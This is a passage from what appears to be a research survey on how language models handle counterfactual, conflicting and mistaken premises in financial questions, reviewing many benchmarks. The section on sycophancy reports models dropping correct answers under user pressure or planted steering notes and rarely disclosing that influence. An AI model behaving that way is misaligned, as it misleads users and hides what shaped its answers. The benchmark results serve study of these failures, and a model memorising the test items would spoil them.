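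| | Reported | Cost fixed in money | Cost fixed as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Cost of sales | 600 | 600 | 660 |
| Gross profit | 400 | 500 | 440 |
| Gross margin | 40.0% | 45.5% | 40.0% |

Both hypothetical columns satisfy the identity, but they correspond to different explanations for the extra revenue. If the company had charged 10% more for the same goods, its costs would probably have stayed near 600. If it had sold 10% more goods at the old price, its costs would probably have risen to about 660.

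In an intermediate case, where each extra unit of revenue adds 0.4 to costs, the formula above gives a cost of 600 + 0.4 × 100 = 640 and a margin of 41.8%. One year's accounts are not enough to determine β, because a cost of 600 on revenue of 1,000 is compatible with any value. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, the prompt contained a series of examples with the same β, and small models trained for the task learned to make accurate predictions from them. A table with five years of revenue and costs could similarly be used to estimate β, but only roughly, because prices, wages and the mix of products also change from year to year.

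The gap widens further down the income statement. With operating expenses of 300, the company's reported operating profit is 100. In the hypothetical case, it becomes 200 if cost stays at the same amount and 140 if cost stays at the same share of revenue.

Adding "all else unchanged" to the question leaves unclear which figures stay fixed. They can't all stay fixed, since gross profit has to change. When revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,100, a cost of sales held at 600 falls from 60% of revenue to 54.5%, while a cost held at 60% of revenue rises to 660. "All other figures in the table unchanged" is a little better, because tables usually give costs as amounts of money. It is safest to name the item, as in "if revenue had been 1,100 and cost of sales still 600".

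In the Fangda Carbon question, too, the rest of the accounts cannot all stay unchanged, because the premise adds about 0.61 billion yuan to total assets and liabilities or equity must rise by the same amount. This doesn't affect the answer, since the growth rate is calculated without either figure. If the question had asked for the ratio of liabilities to assets, the answer would have depended on whether the company had borrowed the money.

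### Premises that cannot hold and premises that leave the answer open

Some premises contradict an accounting identity no matter how the other figures change. Suppose a company has revenue of 1,000, with 600 from retail and 400 from wholesale. A question then assumes that retail revenue was 1,200 while total revenue was still 1,000. Wholesale revenue would have to be −200, which makes no sense. If the question doesn't fix the total, the premise is fine, and total revenue rises to 1,600 with wholesale revenue still at 400.

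A segment's revenue can exceed the company's total revenue, because segments often sell to each other and the company subtracts these internal sales in a line usually labelled "eliminations". A model should therefore check the table's other lines before treating a premise that puts a segment's revenue above the total as impossible.

Other premises are possible but don't determine a single answer. If the company in the income statement example had made a gross profit of 440, its revenue could have been 1,040 with costs of 600, 1,100 with costs of 660, or still 1,000 with costs of 560. When a premise changes a total or a difference, we can't tell from it which components changed.

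Some questions have a definite answer even when the premise is open. If revenue had been 1,100, gross profit would have been above 400 as long as costs rose by less than 100. A model can give this answer without assuming anything about how costs behave.

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to mark these differences. The benchmark has 5,147 causal reasoning cases in ten domains, including 422 on markets and finance. In the 1,241 counterfactual cases, the model reads a scenario and a claim about what would have happened, and labels the claim valid, invalid or conditional. A claim is conditional if it depends on something the scenario leaves open. For example, whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan depends on its other players, its coaches and injuries. Each case also lists "invariants", the facts that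 stay fixed in the hypothetical world.

The labels transfer well to the income statement. For example, a model might claim that gross margin would be 45.5% if revenue were 1,100. This claim is conditional if the question gives only the revenue, valid if the question also fixes cost at 600, and invalid if it fixes cost at 60% of revenue. Listing the invariants in the answer key would make explicit what is held fixed. However, the scheme has no separate label for a premise that cannot hold. A financial test would need a fourth label for this case, because "invalid" would fault the claim rather than the premise.

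Models can also use "conditional" too freely. On a sample of 200 counterfactual cases, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right label 71.5% of the time and the newer GPT-5.2 only 59.5%. In 15% of cases, GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" although the scenario determined the answer. In one of these, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the claim is that it would not have beeped if he hadn't pressed the button. GPT-5.2 called this conditional because the machine might have an internal timer. A model would make a similar mistake in finance if it declined to give a gross margin because costs might have been different, when the question had fixed them at 600.

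The size of the problem is uncertain, because elsewhere Geng and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 defaults to "conditional" 92% of the time, which cannot describe the same 200 cases. Claude Haiku 3.5 made the opposite mistake, inventing causal mechanisms in 34% of cases.

### How pro forma statements handle the same problem

Accountants face these choices when they prepare pro forma statements, which show what a company's results might have been if a transaction had happened earlier. In the United States, companies must file them after a significant acquisition or sale of a business, among other events. The rules are in Article 11 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, which is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

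The income statement in such a filing treats the transaction as if it had taken place at the start of the fiscal year. The SEC's *Financial Disclosures about Acquired and Disposed Businesses* (2020), a guide for smaller companies, divides the changes to the reported figures into three types:

| Adjustment | What it covers | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction accounting | The accounting that the standards prescribe for the transaction | Yes |
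| Autonomous entity | The effects of operating as an independent company | Only if the company used to be part of another |
| Management's | Expected savings from the transaction and any related extra costs | No, and only in the notes |

Transaction accounting adjustments have to spread from the balance sheet to the income statement. Suppose a buyer records an acquired machine at 50 more than its old book value, and the machine has ten years of use left. Depreciation then rises by 5 a year. Under Article 11, companies normally apply the statutory tax rate to such adjustments and show the tax effect separately. At a rate of 25%, tax falls by 1.25 and profit after tax falls by 3.75.

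The required adjustments largely follow from accounting rules, although some values, such as the machine's, can involve estimates. Management's adjustments depend more on what the company does, such as how many jobs it will cut after the merger. Article 11 allows these adjustments only if they have a reasonable basis, and a company that shows savings must also show the related costs. It can't claim to save more on an expense than it spent in the period.

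Some rules specify what must stay fixed. When a company sells a business, for instance, its adjustments cannot remove the past pay of employees who are not leaving with that business. The notes must explain the assumptions behind each adjustment. If the results could differ significantly because of how the transaction is structured, the company must present additional versions to show the range.

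A model could answer the question about revenue of 1,100 in the same style, giving a margin of 45.5% if cost stays at 600 and 40% if cost stays at 60% of revenue.

### How well models follow consequences through

The most direct recent test of whether models can trace the consequences of a premise comes from outside finance. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents *WhatIfBench*, which has 220 open questions about science, history and society, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Six models answered in free text. GPT-5.4 then split each answer into a chain of causes and effects and gave it one score for the share of causal links it supports and another for how well it covers a checklist of points written for the question.

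The average of the two scores ranged from 52.0 out of 100 for GLM-5.1 to 64.6 for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues also sorted the weak answers, those scoring below 60, by type of failure. The most common failure for every model was a causal gap, where the answer states a consequence without showing how the premise leads to it. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Drifting away from the premise was less common, at 15% for GPT-5.5 and between 30% and 39% for the others.

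These results are weak evidence of whether a model would update an inventory total. Questions about a world without smartphones have no exact answer, and the scores partly reflect how fully a model explains its answers. The same company also made the judge and the top-scoring model, although the judge's scores correlated well with those of human judges (0.83, versus 0.94 between humans).

Accounts are easier to check because their identities are exact. *V-FiLLM* (Larsen, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses these identities to generate test questions automatically. It stores items such as gross profit and operating income as formulas and computes the answers from the table. In one example, a company has gross profit of 100,535 and operating income of 80,626. If its revenue were 1,000 higher and the amounts of its costs and expenses stayed the same, rerunning the formulas would give gross profit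 of 101,535 and operating income of 81,626.

V-FiLLM tests the kind of multi-step calculation needed to carry a changed figure through the accounts, though its questions have no counterfactual premises. On 250 questions of up to five steps, the best model, Gemma-31B, scored about 98%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 55%. A strong model should therefore seldom fail at recalculating the dependent items. Deciding which items change when the question doesn't say is probably harder, and V-FiLLM's questions never require it.

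## When a model silently uses the reported figure or its own memory

A model may be able to carry a changed figure through the accounts but still fail to use it. In the Fangda Carbon question, it might ignore the premise and silently take total assets from the table or from memory. Either source may give the same growth rate, but the two errors have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

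When a question overrides a figure reported in the table, a model can still use the reported figure. Both numbers are in the prompt, so this can happen even if the company was not in the model's training data. A model can also replace a figure in the prompt with one from its training. The replaced figure can be in the question, as with Fangda Carbon, or in the table, for example when a new filing restates an old value.

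### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for why a model uses the reported figure is that ordinary questions give it a lot of practice at finding the right cell and very little at replacing the value there. This is also the likely reason for TagOp's low score on TAT-HQA. A model can also lose track of the premise partway through, finding the right row but copying both years' figures from it without substituting the hypothetical one.

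Another possibility is that the model treats the premise as a claim about the company and gives the filing more weight than the user's statement. Repetition may add to this, because a full filing often states total assets several times (in the balance sheet, a multi-year summary and the discussion of results), while the question states the premise once.

Whether a model answers from memory should depend on how much it has learned about the company. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites research that links this behaviour to the model's familiarity with the subject and to competition between its mechanisms for recalling facts and for copying from the prompt. It also cites evidence that a model can represent both answers internally while outputting only one.

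Researchers have tested the effects of memory, source and repetition, mostly outside finance. Habit and losing track of the premise are still guesses.

Whether the model used the reported figure or its own memory matters when choosing a remedy. Contrastive decoding compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the supplied document, then boosts the words that the document makes more likely. This should reduce answers from memory. But if the premise is in the question and the reported figure is in the document, it might favour the reported figure. There seems to be no test of this on hypothetical questions.

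### Memory against supplied text

In an early study of these conflicts, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different name and found that models sometimes gave the answer they had memorized. DisentQA, from 2023, used altered passages to train a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Later studies found that large models often follow a coherent text even when it contradicts their memory, especially if that memory is weak.

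Pham Van and Tran's results support the same conclusion. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question fixed and changes only the supplied facts, which come from Wikidata. They also test each model without supplied facts to see what it remembers. For questions a model answered correctly from memory, they then supplied facts that led to a wrong answer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still gave the right answer only 8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12%, although both were free to use their own knowledge. Llama gave a wrong answer in about 20% of these cases and declined to answer in the rest.

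So models in this test usually follow the supplied facts over their own memory. GRACE counts that as a failure because the supplied facts are false, but it is the behavior a user wants when asking a model to accept a counterfactual premise. However, the answers in this test are names, and the questions need no arithmetic.

### ContraTable

*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) builds ContraTable, the most relevant test with tables, from a database of football transfers. Football suits this test because models can recall many of the facts, and the data come in linked tables of players, clubs, countries and games.

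Wang and Liu made a second copy of the database and changed facts that a model is likely to know, such as a country's capital and continent, a club's stadium, and a player's citizenship, height and date of birth. They swapped names, so that one country received another's capital, and shifted numbers and dates slightly. They left the transfer records and the links between tables unchanged.

They then wrote 214 question templates and asked each one once on each database. GPT-5.5 drafted the wording and a program worked out the answers. The questions have three levels of difficulty:

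- Lookup (61 questions) needs one row of one table, as in asking which capital the table lists for a country.
- Joins (79 questions) need several tables. To find the capital of a player's country of citizenship, the model looks up the player first and then the country.
- Multi-step questions (74) often involve dates. Wang and Liu give the example of whether, on a certain day, a player's club was on the same continent as the player's country of citizenship. The model has to work out from the transfer records which club that was.

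The prompt instructed the models to use only the tables and add a short explanation, but did not identify which database they had. GPT-4o then judged the answer and explanation together. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage correct on the original database, then on the altered one, for five of the ten models.

| Model | Lookup | Joins | Multi-step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 | 95.8 / 92.1 |
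| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 | 90.2 / 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 | 84.1 / 72.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 96.7 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 72.2 | 59.5 / 44.6 | 82.2 / 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 | 68.2 / 43.5 |

With the altered facts, GPT-5.4-Mini lost no points on lookup questions, 10.1 points on joins and 18.9 points on multi-step questions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 3.7 points overall, or eight questions. Both are small, cheap versions of their makers' models.

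Wang and Liu conclude that models rely on memory more as the reasoning gets harder. The gap widens from lookup to joins for each of the seven models with the best overall scores, which supports this conclusion. But from joins to multi-step questions, it widens only for GPT-5.4-Mini and shrinks for the other six. Wang and Liu point out that weak models get so many of the hardest questions wrong even on the original database that their accuracy can't fall much further. That doesn't explain why the gap shrank for Gemini, which scored about 95% on the original database at both levels, but the change was only about one point, too small to be meaningful with fewer than 80 questions per level.

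An accuracy gap also doesn't prove substitution. A model might follow the altered table and still answer wrongly because the odd facts lead it to the wrong row. The program fills in the names separately for each database, so the two versions of a question may not be equally hard. And because the judge also reads the explanation, it can mark down a reply whose final answer is right. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed and found many that relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table. This is better evidence of a return to memory than the gap, but they give no count. They leave two checks for later: asking the questions without tables, and counting how many wrong answers match the original fact.

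ContraTable's main limit for studying counterfactual premises is that it changes the table and not the question. It can detect when a model answers from memory instead of the table, but not when a model uses the table's figure instead of the one the question tells it to assume. A model could score 100% on it and still ignore every "if" clause in a financial question.

### The influence of source and repetition

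If a model treats the premise as one claim among several, its answer may depend on who seems to be making the claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models in *Whose Facts Win?*. Each prompt contained two tables that gave different values for a fact about a fictional person, building or product, and the model had to choose one. Because the facts were fictional, the model could not answer from memory.

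They first measured the model's probability of choosing table A with no sources named. Then they labelled the tables, for instance with a government agency on A and a social media user on B, and measured again. The source preference is the difference:

preference = P(A with labels) − P(A without labels)

If the labels raised the probability of A from 50% to 60%, the preference for the government agency would be 10 percentage points. Showing the tables in both orders kept their position from distorting the result.

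Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government and newspapers over both types of individual, and all 13 favoured a table with a named source over one without. Few models abstained when they could. Eight models gave the option "Can't be answered" a probability of about 12% or less.

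Repetition could reverse the ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice and the government's once, every model switched to the repeated value, with an average shift of about 30 points. Attributing a single table to two users, which adds a supporter without repeating the data, produced a shift of only about 6 points. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

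This gives some support to the idea that a filing could outweigh a premise. A company's accounts come from a named institution and may repeat a figure, while the premise usually has no source except the person asking. But the individuals in the experiment are labels on tables, such as an invented username, not the user asking the question. Developers train models to do what the user asks, and a model can accept a user's wrong figure too easily. The experiment also concerned competing factual claims, whereas the credibility of the source shouldn't matter for a stated assumption.

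### What models remember about companies

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for economic and market figures, giving little more than a name and a date. For dates before its training data ended in October 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points on the US unemployment rate and 0.6% on the daily close of the S&P 500. For later dates, the errors were 0.26 points and 17%. It recalled share prices more accurately for larger companies. From 2014 until the cutoff, the average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest.

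*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models, without documents, on 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 American companies. Llama-3-70B came within 10% of the true figure for 54% of companies in 2017, but for only 6% in 1995. A tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. It also multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2, because the model gave a number more often for larger companies. So when a model ignores a premise and answers from memory, its figure may match neither the premise nor the true value.

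Newer models can remember much more. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, October 2026) tested recall of 126 annual revenue figures from 19 companies. Qwen3.8-27B was within 5% of the actual figure in 49% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 84%. Revenue is one of the most widely quoted figures in a company's accounts, so models probably recall a line such as finished goods less accurately.

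A model may remember a figure without using it, though. Ye then had both models search old filings and predict which of two companies would grow faster, once with the real names and once with anonymous ones. If memory influenced the search, the real names should have shifted each model's predictions towards the company whose later revenue it remembered better. Neither model's predictions shifted that way, and DeepSeek's shifted in the opposite direction, for reasons Ye could not establish.

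It is also hard to stop a model from using its memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing it knew from after 2010, then asked for later GDP growth. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the answers were still accurate to 0.05 points on average. When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters. Hiding names doesn't reliably prevent recall either. GPT-4o identified 66% of the large companies and 31% of the small ones from earnings call transcripts with the names, numbers and dates removed.

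### Tests with altered financial data

A few financial studies change the supplied data and look for signs of memory. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs to five trading systems built on GPT-4o, for example by rewriting earnings news or replacing past share prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. The paper treats this as evidence of memorization, and GPT-4o did recall much of the market history in a separate test. But a system that nearly always predicts a rise would also give unchanged answers, without remembering anything. Larsen and colleagues also alter tables in a robustness test for V-FiLLM, but only in cells that the answer doesn't use, so a model that answered from memory would still be right.

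The closest test is in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025). It took questions about company filings, such as total assets, net margin or the ratio of liabilities to assets, and replaced the figures needed to answer them. One version also kept the original figures in the prompt as decoys, labelled as belonging to another period, unit or business segment. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, answered 99 of these questions. They scored 99.7% without the decoys and 99.5% with them. The score with decoys amounts to about three wrong answers out of 594 in each format, so the models used the original figures very rarely, if ever.

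This is reassuring, but the conditions were easy. The models were given only a few facts as evidence and had to cite that evidence for every input. Du and Tang also didn't measure whether the models remembered the original figures. They ran a version with no evidence, but the correct response there was to abstain, and the models always did. The models may not have remembered the figures at all, especially for small companies. The result does fit ContraTable, where strong models had no trouble with altered facts that they could look up.

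Like ContraTable, this test changes the evidence rather than the question. There seems to be no published study that asks questions containing a figure that contradicts a filing and counts how often the model answers from the filing. The BizFinBench.v2 scores give only an upper limit on how often this happens. GPT-5 got 16% of the counterfactual questions wrong, so going back to the reported figure can have changed its answer on at most 16% of them. The real share is probably much lower, because GPT-5 also got 11% of the ordinary questions wrong.

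### Finding out which figure a model used

A direct test would compute the answer from each possible source and see which one a wrong answer matches. For Fangda Carbon, the tester can separate the table from memory by also changing the table, say to 19.8 billion yuan, with liabilities reduced to match. Each source then leads to a different growth rate:

| Source of the 2024 figure | Total assets (billion yuan) | Growth rate |
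|---|---|---|
| The question | 20.9831 | −0.0334 |
| The altered table | 19.8000 | −0.0879 |
| Memory, if accurate | 20.3720 | −0.0615 |

The last row depends on the figure the model has memorized, so the test needs a closed-book control. The tester asks for Fangda Carbon's total assets in 2024 with no table, in several wordings, as Ye did for revenue. The tester then uses the model's answer in the calculation instead of the true figure. If that answer is 20.5 billion, the result would be −0.0556, and a tester looking only for −0.0615 would miss it. Ye's 5% margin is fine for checking whether a model's recall is roughly right, but it is too wide here because the premise is only 3% above the true value.

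A model that fails to recall a figure may still have it in memory, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that another prompt may bring it out. GPT-4o's average error on Apple's month-end share price fell from 36% to 6% when the prompt included the two previous months' prices. Part of that improvement needs no memory, because a month-end price is usually close to the previous one. A table with four other years of total assets might help in the same way. A useful second control is therefore a filing published after the model's training ended. If the model ignores the premise just as often with that filing, memory is not the main cause.

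The tester should also ask the ordinary version of the question, to confirm that the model can do the calculation. Questions with many possible answers, such as a growth rate to four decimal places, work best because a mistaken answer will rarely match the original one by accident. ContraTable's question about continents has only two possible answers, yes and no, so whenever the original and altered databases give different answers, any mistake on the altered one matches the original fact.

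A match shows which number the model used, but not why. An answer of −0.0879 could come from habit, from losing track of the premise or from a decision that the filing was more reliable. Small changes to the question could help distinguish these causes. If stating the premise twice makes the model use it more often, repetition or attention is part of the problem. If attributing the figure to the company's auditor has the same effect, the model is probably judging whether the premise is credible.

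## When the premise is a mistake and whether models notice

A question can present a wrong figure as fact, as in "By what percentage did Fangda Carbon's total assets of 20.98 billion yuan in 2024 fall short of the year before?" A model that accepts the figure calculates 3.34% and makes no arithmetic error, but the user gets a wrong growth rate and still believes the wrong balance. To prevent this, the model has to notice that the table gives 20.37 billion and tell the user.

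### From a wrong figure to a flag

Noticing takes several steps:

1. Locate the matching reported figure. Here it is in the row for total assets, under 2024.
2. Align the two figures, so that both have the same unit, cover the same period and use the same definition.
3. Compare them.
4. Decide whether the difference matters. A user who writes 20.4 billion for 20.372 billion has only rounded.
5. Tell the user.

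In the fourth step, the size of the gap between two figures is a poor guide to whether it matters. The two figures for Fangda Carbon are only 3% apart, but using one instead of the other nearly halves the calculated decline. It is safer to work out the answer with both figures and see whether it changes.

If a model fails at any of these steps, the user sees the same thing, an answer that doesn't flag the mistaken premise. Tests therefore have to isolate each step to show where models go wrong.

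In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to 1,826 paragraphs of financial news, such as turning revenue growth of 8% into 28%. When models had to judge whether a single paragraph was accurate, the best of 14 was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they saw the original next to the altered version, they identified the type of change 85% to 97% of the time. The models can't be blamed much for the low score, because often nobody could tell from the paragraph alone that growth was really 8%. But a model is unlikely to notice a wrong premise from how it is worded, so it has to find the reported figure.

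### Conflicts that disappear on inspection

Many apparent conflicts come from the second step. In the TAT-QA example, the table lists gaming revenue as 11,386, with "in millions" in a header. A user who writes "$11.4 billion" is right, but a model that overlooks the header will compare two numbers that differ by a factor of about a million.

The document can also have the wrong scale, as Fangda Carbon's table probably does for 2020. A user who writes "19.2 billion" for that year contradicts the table and is almost certainly correct. The model should still mention the discrepancy, but without blaming the user.

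Restatements make it harder to tell whether a premise is mistaken. Suppose a company reports revenue of 500 for 2023, then sells a division and restates the figure as 460 in its next annual report so that readers can compare the two years. A user who quotes 500 has copied the figure correctly from the original filing. A model that has only the newer report can detect that 500 and 460 differ but not why, so it can safely answer that this report gives 460, but not that the user has made a mistake.

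### Checking descriptions against data

The Financial Data Description task in BizFinBench.v2 covers most of these steps. The model receives tables of correct data and a numbered list of statements about them, and must return the numbers of the statements that contain errors. In a second version of the task, it returns the numbers of the correct statements instead. The task has 3,803 questions, with prompts averaging about 3,600 tokens.

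The published example shows why alignment takes care. One statement gives an American company's growth in return on equity as 83.91% in the second quarter of 2020. The matching column contains that figure, but its header, which refers to the change from one quarter to the next, is easy to misread as return on equity itself. Another statement compares free cash flow of "-4954.02 ten thousand USD" with earlier quarters in "hundred million USD". The model has to convert the first figure to about −$50 million and the earlier ones to between $131 million and $434 million.

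With answer-only prompts, GPT-5 scored 68.3% and Gemini-3 scored 69.7%, the highest of the 21 models. The two financial experts scored 94.5%. GPT-5 scored 89.2% on the same benchmark's ordinary calculations, so it was better at using figures than at checking them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-5's score to 49.3% and Gemini-3's to 54.9%.

Guo and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so a low score could come from missed errors or from objections to correct statements. The model is also told to look for errors, whereas a user with a mistaken premise wouldn't give that warning. The scores therefore probably overstate how often a model would notice a wrong figure unprompted.

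### False alarms on correct accounts

Panda's FinVerBench tests whether models can detect a single altered figure in a set of financial statements, and it measures missed errors and false alarms separately. The statements come from 10-K annual reports filed with the SEC, and the alterations vary across six sizes. The models judged 62 altered sets of statements and 43 correct ones. The prompt included a list of relationships to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences.

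| System | Altered statements flagged (%) | Correct statements flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Program with 15 fixed checks | 51.6 | 0.0 |

Newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5) also flagged every set of statements, so their answers did not show which sets had errors.

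In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 had found a real but harmless difference. For Cisco, it correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with the $35.0 billion total for current assets. The remaining $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement left out. GPT-4.1 had treated the listed items as complete. For Berkshire Hathaway, one of the two companies it cleared, it described the accounts as consistent at the level of detail given. It included no such qualification in any of the 41 false alarms.

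The prompt partly explains the 100% rates, because its checklist contains simplified sums that hold only when every component is visible. Panda wrote another version that warns models about this but has not yet compared models on it. These models' rates come from one prompt and might be much lower with a better one.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect result also needs some qualification. A change of 0.5% turned $532 million into $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the stray decimals gave the error away. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79.0% of the errors, still without a false alarm. The decimals also explain why small errors were no harder to find than large ones in the unrounded test. (This is the same model that scored 28.4% on Financial Data Description, so success at checking accounts seems to depend heavily on the format.)

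A wrong premise should be easier to check than a whole set of accounts, because the model only has to compare one stated figure with one reported figure. But a model could still make the same mistake as in the Cisco case. If a user correctly gives current assets as $35.0 billion and the table lists only the three components, the model might wrongly change the figure to $18.2 billion.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. The hardest group included contradictions between distant passages, such as a report that states 10.9% growth when its own table shows 5.7%. Human reviewers found fewer of the errors in this group than GPT-4o did (44% against 57%), but a larger share of their objections were right (85% against 28%).

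### When the user disagrees with a correct answer

Unlike these tests, which put the error in a document, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the information the model receives about the user. The paper tests for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, on two sets of questions about companies' filings. FinanceBench supplies the relevant part of the filing, while Finance Agent, an agentic test, requires the model to find the information itself by calling tools.

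They tried to sway the models in three ways:

- Rebuttal: once the model has answered, a further user message rejects the answer and asks it to try again, even if the answer was right.
- Contradiction: the message also proposes a specific wrong answer.
- Preference: a note about the user's beliefs or habits, which conflicts with the correct answer, reaches the model along with the question. A language model wrote a note for each question. The note appears either directly in the prompt or as the result of a tool that looks up the user's profile.

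The table shows the percentage of correct answers on FinanceBench. For the last column, another model first tried to remove the note from the prompt.

| Model | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | Note in prompt | Note from tool | Note filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 | 79 | 67 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 83 | 83 | 84 | 47 | 43 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 | 73 | 71 |
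| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 72 | 45 | 45 | 61 | 71 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 | 39 | 61 |
| GLM-4.7 | 81 | 73 | 70 | 27 | 45 | 58 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 79 | 74 | 76 | 27 | 35 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 | 33 | 65 |

(The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with the note in the prompt as 45% in two places and 62% in another. Its contradiction score may really be the 62%.)

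Rebuttals lowered the average by only six points, and GPT-5.2 improved, presumably because some of the rejected answers were wrong. Zhao and colleagues call the effect of rebuttals and contradictions low to modest. That description seems too mild for contradictions, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 20 points here and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 50% to 22% on Finance Agent.

Putting the notes in the prompt lowered the average score far more, from about 84% to 38%. Neutral notes, such as a user's preference for two decimal places, left it at 83%, so the models were reacting to the content and not just to the extra text. On Finance Agent, the average fell from about 53% to 32%, though Claude Opus 4.5's score stayed about the same.

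One reason may be that a note is there from the start and can shape the calculation, while a rebuttal arrives after the model has worked out an answer. The notes were also unusually strong, because the model that wrote them knew the correct answer and had instructions to steer the response away from it.

Not every lost point reflects a mistaken premise, either. In one published note about growth at the software company Palantir, an analyst has reported AI assistants for calculating a rate above 18% and insists on 15% to 17%, which is plain pressure towards a wrong figure. In another, about Amazon's days payable outstanding (how long a company takes to pay its suppliers), the user's team bases the measure on a 360-day year and year-end payables, with no adjustment for inventory. The answer from a model that follows this note won't match the answer key, but it may well be the number the team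 wanted.

Models should mention the note's influence on their answers, but they usually didn't. When the note was in the FinanceBench prompt, they acknowledged its effect in 23% to 49% of their answers. They didn't acknowledge this effect in 52% to 85% of their wrong answers. On Finance Agent, where the note came from a tool, Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned it.

Filtering the notes raised the FinanceBench average from 38% to 65%, recovering somewhat more than half of the loss. Another remedy gave the note a reliability score of 0.05 and the evidence from the filing a score of 0.95. This brought Claude Opus 4.5 from 55% back up to 83% and GPT-5.2 from 49% to 65%, but it barely changed DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5-Nano. Zhao and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 1,000 financial questions, half of them with misleading notes. Its accuracy with a note in the prompt rose from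 36% to 38%.

Filters would be risky for counterfactual questions. A filter that removes whatever conflicts with the filing might remove the user's stated assumption, and the main model would then answer a question the user didn't ask.

### Missing premises

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a different fault, in which the question leaves out something the answer requires. They took 1,178 questions in the style of the professional exams for financial analysts and Chinese accountants, and made 842 incomplete versions by removing a condition such as the valuation method, the accounting standard or the outlook for interest rates.

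To find a contradiction, a model has to compare two values it has been given, but to find a missing premise, it has to work out what the calculation needs and notice what is absent. For example, the question about gross margin if revenue were 1,100 doesn't give the cost of sales. A model tends to fill in a common default when a premise is missing, and it can pick one of the two figures when they contradict each other.

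In the original version of one RealFin question, a bond's yield is expected to fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The revised version omits the number and asks how large the fall will be, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 and reported a confidence of 85. The answer key still counts 25 as correct, so a correct guess earns a point. GPT-5.1-mini's score on the English questions rose from 80.6% to 89.0% when conditions were missing, but this is not evidence that it noticed the omissions.

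Dai and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini scored 68.2% in English and 30.6% in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.9% and 36.2%. Choosing "none of the above" doesn't show that a model understood the problem. GPT-OSS-120B chose it for 89.1% of the English questions but named the missing condition in only 20.7%. Among the open-weight models that usually chose it, Fin-R1, a seven-billion-parameter financial model, had the smallest gap, choosing it 84.5% of the time and naming the missing condition 42.5% of the time.

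### Noticing and staying silent

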